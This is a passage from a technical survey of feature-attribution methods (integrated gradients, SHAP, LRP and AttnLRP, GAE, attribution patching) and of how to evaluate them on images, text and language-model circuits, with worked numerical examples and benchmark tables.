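This weakens the objection that only contrived models cause trouble. However, the theorem explains only part of the result, since it does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes. The gradient may fail on images because an image network's slopes can fluctuate sharply over short distances, which is the explanation Smilkov and colleagues suggested for noisy heat maps. With 20 test examples per dataset, small differences between methods deserve little weight.

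Predicting the direction of an effect can also require a different attribution than predicting its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP rankings of a language model's internal components disagreed with the measured effects of deleting those components. Scores computed for the individual input predicted the direction of an effect better than global scores did. They also seemed to predict importance better, but that advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for which components were active. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

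Other end-task tests measure whether attributions help people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that attributions helped users in some of three realistic scenarios but not in others. One failure involved ImageNet photographs, and the paper suggests that the explanations there may have been too complex. It also found that deletion scores were only weakly related to usefulness, perhaps negatively.

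That finding is a reason not to choose a method for a user by its deletion score alone. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion scores are a flawed measure of faithfulness and an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. The tasks in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments avoid this ambiguity because each has an answer that depends only on the model.

### Worst cases and other questions

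Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that training may favour models on which attributions work better than in the theorem's worst case. The worst case covers every function in the class, including ones that no training procedure would produce. *XAudit* (2022) studied a related problem, in which an auditor uses explanations to query a model fewer times. Its worst-case results were also pessimistic, but in experiments every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries.

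This reply can be right for some networks and wrong for others. Someone who relies on it needs evidence that the network is well behaved near the inputs of interest. Good accuracy is not such evidence, because the functions f and g are both accurate at x = 1 if the correct output there is 1.

Another reply is that the theorem tests contribution scores on the slope question. Integrated gradients answers the contribution question correctly for both f and g. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces failures of this sort to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) likewise separates attribution from counterfactual explanation, which looks for changes that would alter an outcome.

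The distinction is correct. The theorem rules out using contribution scores to predict what happens when a feature changes from its present value, but it doesn't refute the scores themselves. *Aumann-SHAP* divides up the change in output when the input moves from its present value to a chosen alternative. For a move from 1 to 1.1, the change to be explained is 0.1 for f and −0.2 for g, so the signs are right.

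Attributions also don't reveal whether a feature is related to the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that integrated gradients, SHAP, LRP and several other methods give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. The 12 unrelated features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data were suppressor variables. In a simpler case, one sensor records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + n, and another records only the interference, x₂ = n. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers s. With a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of −n.

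That score is faithful, but a doctor can't conclude from it that x₂ is associated with a disease, because the score describes the model rather than the data.

### How simple a model has to be

Theoretical work since 2025 clarifies which models allow useful conclusions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start with the set of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The prediction at x rules out every function with a different output there, and the explanation then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than before. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is how well, on average, the best function in the set fits random labels.

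If the user knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient together identify it, so the gradient is informative. If the model may differ from a linear one by smooth wiggles smaller than some ε, the gradient is uninformative, however small ε is, because the slope at x could come entirely from a wiggle. The proof changes the slope of whichever function best fits the random labels, but only in a tiny region around x and without altering its output at any labelled point. The new function has the required gradient and fits the labels just as well.

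By the same argument, gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and its output is bounded, as are SHAP values for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as small slopes and curvature for gradients, or shallow trees for SHAP. A developer could also make an explanation informative by attesting that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of x rather than at x alone.

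Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additional information, current explanations of single predictions are meaningless for auditing. They find it hard to imagine that these explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, their example of a right to explanation. "Meaningless" goes further than their definition supports. An uninformative gradient still gives the exact slope at x, which is enough for someone who wants only that. But it doesn't show how the model behaves at other inputs, even nearby ones, which an auditor usually needs to know.

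Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show how far a contribution score can be from the slope. They consider methods that are complete and linear and give zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, the score of feature i is then

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x) + rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a remainder caused by curvature. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the length of the list of remainders is at most LdM/2. Here M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of features, and L limits how much the scores can change when the model's outputs change slightly.

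For f(x) = ax² − x with an input of 1 and a reference of 0, slope times distance is 2a − 1, the score is a − 1, and the remainder is −a. When a is 0.1, the model is almost linear, and slope times distance (−0.8) is close to the score (−0.9). When a is 0.8, they are 0.6 and −0.2, so the score gives the wrong sign for the slope. The bound gives no guarantee for the function g, because g has a sharp kink, which amounts to unlimited curvature.

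The bound requires a finite L, and integrated gradients doesn't have one when there are two or more features. Adding ε · sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than ε, but on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it changes the score of x₁ by εk, which grows without limit as k increases. Still, a similar bound for integrated gradients follows directly from its formula. The slopes it averages differ from the slope at x by at most M times the distance travelled, so the remainders shrink as the curvature or the distance to the reference decreases.

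These results concern explanations of a single model, whereas the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns using one feature ranking for many models that use correlated features differently.

### Querying the model directly

Once a user has stated the question precisely, running the model on changed inputs may be simpler than computing an attribution. In the opening example, one run at x = 1.1 shows that f rises and g falls. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach for well-defined tasks and show that repeated evaluations can outperform complicated attribution methods. For a question about several features, the user draws random inputs from the range of changes that matter and checks whether the model behaves as claimed.

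The cost rises steeply with the number of features. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether any combination of allowed changes would lead to approval, and that a change works only if every feature falls within a particular tenth of its range. The number of random queries needed to find such a change with 90% probability is:

| Features changed together | Share of combinations that work | Queries needed |
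|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22 |
| 2 | 1% | 230 |
| 4 | 0.01% | about 23,000 |
| 10 | one in 10 billion | about 23 billion |

A successful query gives the user a change that works, but a search that finds none shows only that such changes are rare or absent.

Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of queries and state that 20,000 are enough for a sensitivity of over 90% in a case with several features, but their formula gives about 88%. More seriously, their proof does not account for models whose output peaks at the edge of the allowed range. Part of the region around such a peak lies outside the range and is never searched. Each feature at its limit halves the part that can be searched, so a peak with four features at their limits can take about 16 times as many queries to find.

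Random search over all the pixels of a photograph is therefore hopeless, but many questions don't require it. Testing whether one specific change to an area alters the prediction takes a single query, although the altered image may be out-of-distribution. Testing one column of a table over its whole range takes a few dozen queries.

People outside the organisation that runs a model have a harder task, because the explanations they receive may be invented. Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studies an auditor or group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check them for consistency. When there are many features, this can take an impractically large number of queries. The difficulty depends largely on how local the explanations are. If each one applies only to a small region around its input, the auditor rarely has two that cover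 the same region and could contradict each other.

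## Attributions in language models and their internal components

A language model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. In BERT-base, a model trained to fill in hidden words, the list has 768 entries. Gradient-based methods compute a score for each entry, because a token itself cannot increase by a small amount. The user then has to combine the 768 scores into one score for the token. Integrated gradients (IG) usually adds them, which preserves completeness. For the plain gradient, some researchers take the mean of the slopes and others take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. This choice can greatly change the token's score. If a token had just two slopes, 3 and −3, the mean would be 0 and the norm about 4.2.

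Text also lacks the intermediate values that pixels have. Blending a photograph with a black image gives a dimmer photograph, but the point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a reference embedding does not correspond to any token. IG computes many of its gradients at such points. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) uses the term "word-approximation error" for the average distance from the points on a path to the nearest real token.

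### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most comparisons of text attributions use two measures from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let F be the probability of the predicted class, x the text and T its highest-scoring tokens, often the top 20%. Then

comprehensiveness = F(x) − F(x without T),
sufficiency = F(x) − F(T alone).

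High comprehensiveness is good and so, confusingly, is low sufficiency. The two measures are single points on a deletion curve and an insertion curve.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and an attribution ranks "lovely" first. Without that word the probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only that word the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. If the review also calls the film "charming", removing "lovely" might lower the probability only to 0.88. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.02, although sufficiency would still be 0.05.

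Removing tokens can leave a text unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting them puts the remaining words next to new neighbours, and keeping only the top 20% reduces a 20-token sentence to four. Replacing each removed token with a mask token preserves the positions, but Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, point out that BERT doesn't see mask tokens during fine-tuning for classification.

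A model that never learned to handle gaps may respond to the gap as well as to the missing word. Suppose the logit for "positive" is 2, and every mask token lowers it by 1 whatever word it replaces. Masking an irrelevant word then lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.73, which gives that word a comprehensiveness of 0.15. If every gap had the same effect, we could still compare rankings fairly by removing the same number of tokens for each, but the effect of a real gap probably depends on where it is. *ERASER* describes measuring faithfulness as a problem that needs more research.

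### Zero, padding, mask and average embeddings

Researchers commonly choose among four references for text:

- The zero vector. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, though they concede that it is not a valid input. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) suspects that this reference is why IG showed no clear pattern in its question-answering example.
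- The padding token, which fills short texts up to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that its embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a meaningful word.
- The mask token. Enguehard prefers it because training has taught the model to accept it in place of any word.
- The average of all the embeddings, which resembles the uniform grey picture that some researchers use for photographs.

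Enguehard compared padding with masks on classifiers of film reviews. IG had these comprehensiveness scores:

| Model | SST2, padding | SST2, mask | IMDB, padding | IMDB, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.186 | 0.534 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.441 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.117 | 0.302 |

Enguehard also reports log-odds, the change in the logarithm of the class probability when the top words are masked, but these results are harder to compare. Gradient times input doesn't use a reference, so changing the reference shouldn't affect its results. On SST2 with BERT, its comprehensiveness stayed at 0.092, but its log-odds moved from −0.454 to −0.263. The replacement value in the log-odds test therefore seems to have changed from padding to masks along with the reference.

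*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion about masks. Its model, BERTAgent, is based on RoBERTa and rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. All four reference inputs gave similar comprehensiveness and sufficiency on four datasets, but the mask was consistently the worst by a small, statistically significant margin. The researchers chose the zero vector, partly because the model's output there was closest to zero, although completeness does not require the output at the reference to be zero.

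Enguehard explained class probabilities using 50 steps, whereas Aghababaei and colleagues explained a rating using 300 and counted any change in output as a success, even one in the wrong direction. Neither study shows which of these differences matters, so the large gains from masks on film reviews may not carry over to other tasks.

Many text generators are autoregressive, meaning that they learn only to predict the next token, and have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that zero vectors and padding are both out-of-distribution for these models, because they never learned to treat either as missing information. Enguehard uses padding instead of a mask for GPT-2, an early model of this kind. The 2026 paper uses the mask as the reference for its own model, which saw masks throughout training, but the blends between a mask and a word are still not tokens.

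### Paths that stay near real tokens

Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG replaces the straight line with a path that passes close to real words. It starts at the word and works back towards the reference:

1. Find the words whose embeddings are nearest to the current one and choose one of them as an anchor.
2. Keep each entry of the anchor that lies between the original word's value and the reference value.
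3. Replace the other entries with values a small step from the original word towards the reference.
4. Use the result as a point on the path, and repeat the search from the anchor.

If the word is at (4, 2), the reference is at (0, 0) and the method uses ten steps, an anchor at (3, 3) becomes (3, 1.8). Its second coordinate changes because 3 lies outside the range from 0 to 2, so the method replaces it with 2 − 2/10. The adjusted point is no longer a real word, so the word-approximation error falls but does not reach zero. On SST2 with DistilBERT, the error fell from 0.344 to 0.229, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310.

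These results used padding as the reference. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with masks, ordinary IG had higher comprehensiveness than Discretized IG in all nine combinations of model and dataset (0.445 versus 0.384 for DistilBERT on SST2). In these tests, the reference mattered more than the path's distance from real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another path near real words and reports better results than existing methods on almost every measure for sentiment classification and question answering.

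Enguehard's own method, Sequential IG, addresses a different problem. Ordinary IG blends every word with the reference at once, so the sentences along the path may mean something else or nothing. Sequential IG keeps all the other words fixed and moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding. For entry j of word i, the score is

(xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢⱼ (x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) dα,

where x̄ⁱ is the sentence with only word i masked, and x̄ᵢⱼ is entry j of the mask. Within each word, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ).

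That sum is the drop in output when a mask replaces the word. One run of the model per word would give the same number without any gradients, and the rescaling that Sequential IG applies afterwards doesn't change the ranking. Yet the method computes 50 gradients for each word, and took about five days on 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT. Its good scores, such as a comprehensiveness of 0.392 on SST2 with BERT against 0.345 for IG, are therefore evidence for removing words one at a time, but little evidence about the path.

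Removing words one at a time also gives almost no credit to words that duplicate each other, such as "lovely" and "charming". Aghababaei and colleagues found that, with a zero reference, Sequential IG beat ordinary IG only in comprehensiveness on very short texts, and took at least ten times as long.

### Shortcuts planted in text

Bastings and colleagues tested attributions on classifiers with known shortcuts. They added 20% more examples to three datasets, and invented tokens in each added example determined its label. In the simplest version, one token gave the label. In another, that token counted only if a second token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens gave the label. BERT models trained on the expanded datasets classified at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time. Because the labels were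 otherwise random, the shortcut must have determined at least 99.4% of the predictions.

The table gives each attribution's precision for BERT, which is the share of the shortcut tokens that the attribution ranked at the top. LIME fits a linear model to BERT's outputs on copies of the text with tokens removed at random.

| Method | SST2, one token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, one token | IMDB, ordered pair | Toxicity, one token | Toxicity, ordered pair |
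|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| IG, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| IG, mask reference | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| IG, padding reference | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
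| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, which some researchers had dismissed because it has no sign, found nearly every shortcut, while the mean of the gradient's components missed more than half. IG's performance depended heavily on the reference, but no reference brought it close to the L2 norm overall. With a zero reference, IG did exactly as well as gradient times input, so averaging gradients along the path didn't improve the results.

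Some of IG's misses may correctly reflect how little a token contributed relative to the reference. If the output at the reference already favours one class, a token that signals that class can add little. On a dataset split equally between two classes, this could account for misses on about half the examples, which is too few to explain a precision of 0.28 on IMDB's one-token shortcut.

The L2 norm did not have the same advantage on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. It scored 0.51 to 0.56 on ordered pairs, typically finding one of the two tokens, while IG with a zero reference scored 0.80 to 0.95. Each result comes from a single trained model. The evidence supports using the L2 norm to look for simple word shortcuts in BERT, which is how Bastings and colleagues frame their advice.

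### How AttnLRP handles attention and normalization

Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, whose attention layers let each token collect information from others. Each layer computes a logit Z for each pair of tokens from a query vector and a key vector. A softmax turns these logits into attention weights A that add up to 1. The output O = AV is the average of the tokens' value vectors V, weighted by A. Ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides relevance among inputs multiplied by fixed weights, but in attention both factors of each product depend on the input.

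AttnLRP, from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adds rules for these operations:

- When two quantities are multiplied, each receives half the relevance of the product.
- Through the softmax, a logit receives Z · (R_A − A · ΣR_A), where R_A is the relevance of its attention weight and the sum covers all the weights that the softmax produced together.
- Through a normalization layer, each entry keeps its relevance, as though the layer divided by a constant.

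*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes a rule under which activation functions also pass relevance back unchanged. It reports that early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the blocks containing these functions.

AttnLRP's normalization rule keeps relevance from canceling out in normalization layers. Suppose a layer divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries. For (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. Doubling both entries would leave this output unchanged, so the entries multiplied by their true slopes must sum to zero. These products are 0.54 and −0.54. AttnLRP instead assigns the whole 0.85 to the first entry and nothing to the second, although setting the second entry to 0 would raise the first output to 1.41.

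The rule for products has a different weakness, which is that it violates implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. Computing the product as (x₁·x₂)·x₃ gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as x₁·(x₂·x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. IG with a zero reference gives 8 to each factor in either order.

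The softmax rule can miss large effects because it uses the slope at one point. For example, if two tokens have logits of 10 each, each has an attention weight of 0.5. If each weight has a relevance of 0.5, the rule assigns each logit a relevance of 10 · (0.5 − 0.5 · 1) = 0. But lowering the first logit to 0 would reduce its weight from 0.5 to almost nothing.

You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. They tested both methods with BERT on two sets of film reviews, using two measures. The first is the correlation between the attributions and leave-one-out scores, where a token's score is the drop in output when the model ignores it. The second is the gap between the results of removing the least important tokens first and removing the most important tokens first, where a larger gap is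 better.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

They take the higher correlation on SST as a sign that the softmax rule introduces errors, mainly in the middle and later layers. But leave-one-out is a poor standard for judging attributions, because it gives duplicated evidence a score of zero. On IMDB, the gap for leave-one-out was less than half that of either LRP method.

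The study covers BERT and a small attention network for digits, so its findings may not apply to text generators. Achtibat and colleagues tested generators, including LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and report that their own method, AttnLRP, was more faithful than the alternatives.

### A critique of weighted attention maps

Another family of methods scores tokens from the attention weights themselves. Its best-known member is GAE, short for Generic Attention-model Explainability. GAE multiplies each attention weight by its slope, discards negative results and averages over the layer's attention heads. This gives a matrix B for each layer. GAE then multiplies the layers together:

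(I + B_L) · … · (I + B₂) · (I + B₁),

where I is the identity matrix, which stands for the information that each token carries forward unchanged.

Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* that this multiplication makes no sense, because an attention weight times its slope is already an estimated contribution to the output. If the output is in metres, each entry of B is too, so the expanded product adds metres from the single matrices to square metres from pairs and cubic metres from triples.

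Because of this flaw, changing the units of the model's output can reverse the ranking of tokens. Suppose one token gets 0.10 from the single matrices and 0.01 from pairs, while another gets 0.09 and 0.015. The first ranks higher, with a total of 0.11 against 0.105. Multiplying the output by 10 multiplies the single terms by 10 and the pair terms by 100, so the second token then ranks higher, with 2.4 against 2.0.

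Cui and Fan explain that GAE gives good results because the numbers it multiplies are small. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average entry of B in a vision transformer was about 0.00002, so the products were close to zero. On a removal test, GAE's results were nearly the same as those from adding the layers' matrices. In a toy network of three layers, the single terms for two image patches were 0.047 and 0.050, and the products added about 0.001 to each. With inputs 10,000 times larger, the single terms were about 500 and the products were several million.

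The mathematical objection holds for any transformer, but the measurements come from one image classifier, one object detector and one model that answers questions about pictures. No one has yet measured whether the products are equally small in a text generator.

Their replacement, Cumulative Asset Holdings, sums a token's IG scores at the input to every attention layer, which can inflate the totals of tokens whose information moves later. Suppose two image patches contribute equally to the output, but the network moves one patch's information into its summary token after the first layer and the other's after the tenth. The first patch's score is then counted once and the second's ten times. Cui and Fan judge the method only by its completeness error, which wouldn't reveal this imbalance.

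### Estimating the effect of internal components

Researchers also attribute outputs to parts of the model, such as attention heads and neurons. They often look for a circuit, a small set of components that carries out a particular task. The direct way to test a component is activation patching, which uses two prompts. The first might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The contrasting prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so the correct next word is "John". Let M be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one component's activation a with its value a′ from the contrasting prompt, and record the change in M.

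This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a,

with the slope taken on the original prompt. When a is a list of numbers, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The estimate is exact if M is linear in the activation. Saturation breaks it, as it breaks gradient times input. With M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), a = 2 and a′ = 0, the estimate is 0, although patching lowers M by 1.

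EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages the slope over several runs:

(a′ − a) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂M/∂a, at the embeddings e + (k/m)(e′ − e).

Here e and e′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The name stands for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, where the edges are the connections between components that the method scores. For an edge, a′ − a is the change in the sending component's output, and the slope is the gradient of M with respect to the receiving component's input. In the saturated example, if a moves evenly from 2 to 0, the average slope approaches 1/2 and the estimate approaches the correct value of −1.

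Averaging over blended embeddings does not guarantee completeness for an internal component, because its activation may not change at a constant rate as the embedding changes. Suppose the activation is a = e², where e is the embedding, and M = a². When e goes from 2 to 0, a falls by 4 and M falls by 16. The slope of M with respect to a is 2a, which averages 8/3 over the blended embeddings. Multiplying this by the change of −4 in a gives about −10.7. Blending the activation itself would give the full −16, but would require separate runs for different parts of the model.

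EAP-IG can also disagree with activation patching for a good reason. Let M be the smaller of a₁ + a₂ and 1, with both activations at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching either activation alone changes nothing, because the other keeps M at 1. EAP-IG gives each activation a score of −0.5, and the two scores add up to the effect of patching both. A researcher looking for backup components would prefer the EAP-IG scores.

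### What counts as zero inside a model

In these methods, the contrasting prompt is the reference input. A component with the same activation on both prompts scores zero, even if the model's output depends heavily on it. In the example, a component that detects that a name should come next is equally active on both prompts, so it scores zero. The scores explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it produces a name at all.

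Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on applying IG between the layers of a network, considers references that need no second prompt. It finds no principled way to choose between the obvious candidates, a zero activation and the average activation over a dataset. With the average, attribution scores don't add up across several layers, because the reference for one layer doesn't produce the reference for the next. For example, if an activation is −1 or 1 equally often, its average is 0 and a ReLU maps that to 0, but the average output of the ReLU is 0.5.

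The post defends IG partly on the grounds that it takes less compute than removing features. With d features per layer, measuring how every feature in one layer affects every feature in the next takes about d² runs by removal and about d times the number of steps with IG. For 1,000 features and 50 steps, that is about a million runs by removal and 50,000 with IG. A commenter on the post rejected the basic approach, arguing that gradients at a zero or average activation are irrelevant and that completeness is not worth having.

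Combining scores over a dataset involves another choice. A connection that scores 3 on one prompt and −3 on another averages 0, even though it matters on both. The post therefore uses the root mean square, which is 3 here, but the resulting scores no longer satisfy completeness.

### Circuit scores depend on the replacement

To test a circuit, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. They may use zeros, averages over a dataset or activations from a contrasting prompt, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model's output is M = a + b, with a = 3 and b = 5 on the original prompt, so that M = 8. The circuit contains only a, while b averages 4 over the dataset and is 5 on the contrasting prompt. Replacing b gives an output of 3 with zero, 7 with the average and 8 with the value from the contrasting prompt.

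| Value that replaces b | M with the circuit alone | Share of the original output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 38% |
| Average | 7 | 88% |
| Swapped | 8 | 100% |

All three figures are valid. Setting the activations outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit can produce the entire output, while swapping in activations from the other prompt tests only whether it can produce what distinguishes the two prompts.

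In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report that faithfulness scores for published circuits are highly sensitive to seemingly small changes in how the tester removes the rest of the model. They conclude that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit, and that the choice of what replaces the removed parts determines which task the circuit has to perform. A claim that a circuit recovers 90% of a model's behaviour therefore means little without a description of the replacement used.

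The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) fixes such choices so that researchers can compare methods on the same tasks, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, including EAP-IG, and methods that learn which connections to keep. This is good evidence that averaged gradients are useful for finding circuits, but the results still depend on which activations the benchmark swaps in. Any benchmark that swaps in activations from a contrasting prompt favours methods that use the same prompt as their reference, just as a deletion test with zeros favours integrated gradients from zero in a linear model.

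## Comparing methods across several tests

Different attribution methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use such methods. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. The interviewees mainly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that score sizes from different methods could not be compared directly.

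The researchers turned these answers into six measures of agreement between two attributions. The last column of the table gives each measure's average value, calculated from its definition, for two unrelated random rankings of seven features with random signs, when the top five features are compared (k = 5).

| Measure | What it records | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k features in common | 0.71 |
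| Rank agreement | share in common and in the same position | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | share in common and with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | share in common with the same position and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.50 |

Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 for COMPAS, a dataset of defendants with seven features and a high or low risk score for each. Feature agreement and pairwise agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures, but chance alone would produce this difference.

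The study compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG). On COMPAS, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This held for both logistic regression and a neural network. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between IG and SmoothGrad was 0.001 over pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a correlation of 0.90.

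Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because complex models are harder to explain correctly. The logistic regression results point to another cause. Logistic regression is simple enough for both pairs of methods to be right. Much of the disagreement between them therefore arises because one pair measures slope and the other measures contribution.

### How practitioners choose

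In a second study, 25 people compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network's predictions and said which they would rely on. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its result matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible, but none of the three reasons involves checking the explanation against the network.

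The paper also reports that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements at work or no way of resolving them. That figure is based on only 14 people. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead makes agreement between explanations part of a model's training objective. Training this way produces a different model, and agreement does not show that the explanations are right. For example, gradient times input and IG with a black reference both give every black pixel a score of zero, whether or not it affects the output.

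### What large benchmarks find

Fidelity metrics do not settle such disputes because they disagree with one another. Software now makes it easy to run many of them. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) lists six categories of metrics in the Quantus library: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, randomisation, complexity and axiomatic properties. Localisation metrics check whether the attribution scores fall on a marked object, and complexity metrics give better scores to attributions that concentrate on few features. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) names Captum and Xplique as further toolkits, but says that the field still lacks a standard benchmark. Hedström and colleagues also cite OpenXAI, a 2022 benchmarking tool developed by Krishna and others.

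*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that applies 20 metrics to 17 methods. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (stability under small changes) and three measure complexity.

| Type of input | Datasets | Networks | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, retina scans, RESISC45 | ResNet50, EfficientNet-b0, DeiT | 17 |
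| 3D volumes | adrenal glands, organs, blood vessels | 3D ResNet18, 3D EfficientNet-b0, Simple3DFormer | 17 |
| Point clouds | CoMA, ModelNet40, ShapeNet | PointNet, DGCNN, PC Transformer | 14 |

Three of the methods use attention weights and so apply only to the transformer in each row. This leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric. The benchmark contains 378,000 scores, or 50 for each combination.

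Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each metric, then tested whether the metrics agreed about a given method by using a Levene test to check whether its ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. On images, the ranks of occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) varied significantly less than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. The ranks in the other 73% were not necessarily random, since a test on three to eleven ranks can easily miss real agreement. For KernelSHAP, expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many references, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. This agreement does not mean that the methods performed well, since KernelSHAP's ranks on images were mostly poor.

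The conflict is easy to see in three methods' ranks on images, where 1 is best and 17 worst:

| Metric | Plain gradient | IG | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Deletion | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| ROAD | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Infidelity | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Max-sensitivity | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Relative output stability | 3 | 12 | 1 |

A researcher who reported only insertion and max-sensitivity would conclude that integrated gradients (IG) is clearly better than the gradient. Deletion and relative output stability would support the opposite conclusion.

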